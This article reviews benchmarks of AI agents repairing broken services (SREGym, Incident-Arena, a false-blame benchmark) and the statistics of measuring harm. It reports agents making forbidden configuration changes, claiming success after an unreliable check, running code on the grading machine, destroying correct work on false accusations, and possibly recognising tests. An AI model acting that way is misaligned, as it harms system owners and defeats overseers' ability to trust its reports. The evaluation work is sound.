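Suppose an agent repairs a login service by giving it memory taken from the booking service. Logins recover and the alert clears, but the booking service crashes that evening when traffic rises. A test that could catch this needs:

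- **A working application under load.** With no traffic, the booking service would run normally on less memory.
- **A record of the system before and after.** Comparing settings, permissions and data would reveal the lower memory limit even before anything crashed.
- **Checks on services the task didn't concern.** The tester has to make bookings as well as log in.
- **Repeated runs.** The same agent may move memory in one run and restart the service in the next.

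The test itself also needs checking. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) checked that, on every task, a scripted correct repair passed and an agent that did nothing failed. They also tried a fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success after a single test write happened to work. Software that measured the service rejected all 11 reports.

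### Repair rates in SREGym

SREGym runs applications such as a hotel-booking site and a social network on Kubernetes, with simulated users. It has 90 problems, including a wrong network port, a failing disk, and an overload that programs prolong by retrying failed requests after the original cause is gone. The researchers can add unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself, to see whether these mislead the agent.

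The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist, and then attempts a repair. Software checks whether the fault is gone and whether the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed.

STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of the faults, the highest rate. Claude Code with the same model repaired 75.6%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 repaired 63.7%. With the disturbances added, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while the other two barely changed. Newer models would probably do better.

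None of these percentages measures harm. A failed repair scores zero whether the agent left the system unchanged or made it much worse. Agents repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong, so a successful repair may include unnecessary changes. In one problem, a program on an online shop's website was missing a setting. STRATUS blamed a different program's low memory limit and raised it, which left the real fault in place. The health check would catch an agent that stopped customers' requests from working, but Clark and colleagues don't report collateral damage separately.

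### Repair and safety in Incident-Arena

Incident-Arena does judge the two separately. Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent a broken online shop, business-records system or messaging service modelled on Slack. The faults include missing database permissions and a job queue that runs out of memory. Each agent has an hour and limited permissions.

An outcome check then measures speed, errors and successful requests during three minutes of fresh traffic. A safety check restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, to see whether the repair lasts. It also confirms that protected data are intact and that the agent changed only permitted settings. Ten models produced these results in 3,000 trials:

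| | Passed the safety check | Failed the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Service restored | 1,139 | 990 |
| Service not restored | 246 | 625 |

A test that looked only at the service would have passed 71% of the trials, but only 38% passed both checks.

Agents did not necessarily do harm in all 990 trials where they restored the service but failed the safety check, because a repair that disappears at the next restart fails the check even if the agent broke nothing. A better estimate of harm is the 448 trials, about 15% of all trials, in which the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. In 261 of them, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault, and in 51 it was a protected setting on the database server. This estimate counts forbidden changes whether or not they caused an outage. The agents couldn't see the checks, so an engineer with the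 same instructions might have made some of the same changes.

In the 246 trials that failed only the outcome check, the agent did not repair the service but caused no detected harm. An owner should usually prefer this to a restored service with a forbidden change, because the next engineer at least knows that the service is still broken.

The next table covers the four models with the highest pass rates, averaged over their reasoning settings. The last column is an estimate from the paper's breakdown of failures and excludes trials in which the agent ran out of time.

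| Model | Passed both checks | Chance of passing three times in a row | Made a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | about 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | about 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | about 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | about 6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar pass rates, but Opus made forbidden changes almost three times as often. Twenty tasks are too few to settle either comparison. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's pass rate is 43% to 74%. For Astra's best reasoning setting, the paper gives 60%, 64.3% and 65% in different places.

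Some agents damaged a system they had already repaired. In 38 trials, the agent corrected the number of database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum. Agents that stopped making changes after completing every step of the reference repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept making changes. Harder tasks may explain part of this difference, but an owner could still withdraw write access once a service has been healthy for a set time.

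Agents can also cause damage outside the application. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues say this happened because they left the submission requirements out of the task. A tester who recorded only the application's state would have missed the agent's action.

Few studies test people on the same incidents as agents, so it's hard to tell how much of this damage an engineer would avoid. Fu and colleagues cite one exception, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults on live test databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

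### Damage to work that was already correct

An agent can also cause an outage when someone reports a fault that doesn't exist and the agent tries to fix it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 365 tasks, in which the agent either inherits correct work with notes explaining it or does the work itself. After the researchers confirm that the work is correct, they use a message or file to blame it for a later problem.

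In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The project's history shows that somebody approved the certificate, but only the provider's dashboard, which the agent can't open, could settle the question. The agent should leave the certificate alone and ask for evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it, even after acknowledging that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections.

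The researchers measured harm by replaying later events on the finished system. For this task, those events were 60 attempts to connect. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs with any damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7. GPT-5.6 Sol damaged correct work in 48.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%. When Sonnet 5 did damage, about half of the later events failed on average, compared with almost four-fifths for MiniMax M2.7.

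Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they did cause damage, they had often already found the evidence that supported the work, as in 59% of Sonnet 5's damaging runs. Giving an agent more information therefore only partly solves the problem.

Controls outside the model helped more. Mao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 with a gate that blocked irreversible commands until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed the command a second time. The gate reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 11.9%. A version that switched on only when the agent appeared to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8%. A written instruction requiring new evidence before any reversal did nearly as well, reducing it to 13.2%.

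All the accusations in the benchmark were false, so an agent that ignored them all would do no damage. The results therefore can't show whether the gates and the rule would also stop agents from correcting real mistakes. An owner should test both on a mix of true and false accusations.

### Subtracting the noise

Some apparent damage comes from chance. Language models vary from run to run, and a busy application has slow periods whatever the agent does. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) measured run-to-run variation in an airline customer-service agent. They tested the unchanged agent twice on 50 tasks, with four runs per task each time. The outcome changed between the two tests on 8% of tasks, which is the noise floor.

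They then made three separate changes to the agent's instructions. The rates were 0.24, 0.28 and 0.24, an average of about 0.17 above the floor. If they hadn't subtracted the floor, they would have overstated the effect by nearly half.

Wang and Qi call this rate the "blast radius". It is the share of test tasks whose outcome changed, including those that went from failure to success, and it doesn't measure how many users were harmed. Across the three changes, 18 tasks improved and 20 got worse, so an owner who looked only at the average success rate, which hardly moved, would have missed 20 new failures.

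Their experiment changed the agent rather than a production system, but the same method works for repair tests. The tester runs the application several times with the fault and no agent, and counts how many healthy services get worse. If 4% get worse without an agent and 10% with one, the agent accounts for about six percentage points. GuardedAct's 5.2% collateral damage may include services that would have slowed down without the agent. Incident-Arena's do-nothing runs can't provide this baseline, because there was only one per task and its purpose was to confirm that the fault persisted.

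Wang and Qi first estimated the floor from 20 tasks and found the result too noisy. Using more tasks helped, but repeating the same tasks more often did not. Even with 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.02 to 0.16.

### What the tests leave out

SREGym gives an agent 30 minutes, and Incident-Arena gives it an hour, followed by three minutes of measurement, so neither would reveal that a new logging setting will fill a disk in six weeks. Comparing the settings before and after the repair might reveal it, but only if somebody recognised the change as dangerous.

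The tests also leave out engineers working alongside the agent. SREGym simulates crashes, delays and heavy machine use, but not an engineer editing the same configuration as the agent. Zheng and colleagues did test changes made between an agent's read and its write, but mostly in a simulator. The test applications are also small. The largest in SREGym has 40 services, whereas large companies run thousands.

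An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fu and colleagues removed formatting and phrasing typical of AI-written text from their own tasks to make them harder to recognise as tests, but they don't report whether this worked.

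Rare catastrophes are the hardest to test for. If an agent does serious harm in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Zero failures in 300 runs is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a harm rate of about 1%. An agent that handled 100 incidents a day at that rate would do serious harm about once a day. The upper limit is roughly 3/n:

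| Runs without harm | Harm rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These upper limits are too low when repeated runs of the same task are counted as independent. When Wang and Qi tested an AI judge, all four of its wrong approvals came from one task. The upper limit on its error rate was about 20% when calculated from the number of runs, but near 37% when calculated from the number of tasks. In Incident-Arena, most models had 300 trials, made up of 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks. If a model had done no harm in any of them, it could still do harm on up to about 14% of similar tasks.

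GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.28 per trial in Incident-Arena, so 30,000 trials would cost about $98,000 in model fees. A large company could afford that, but it would also have to create 30,000 different incidents.
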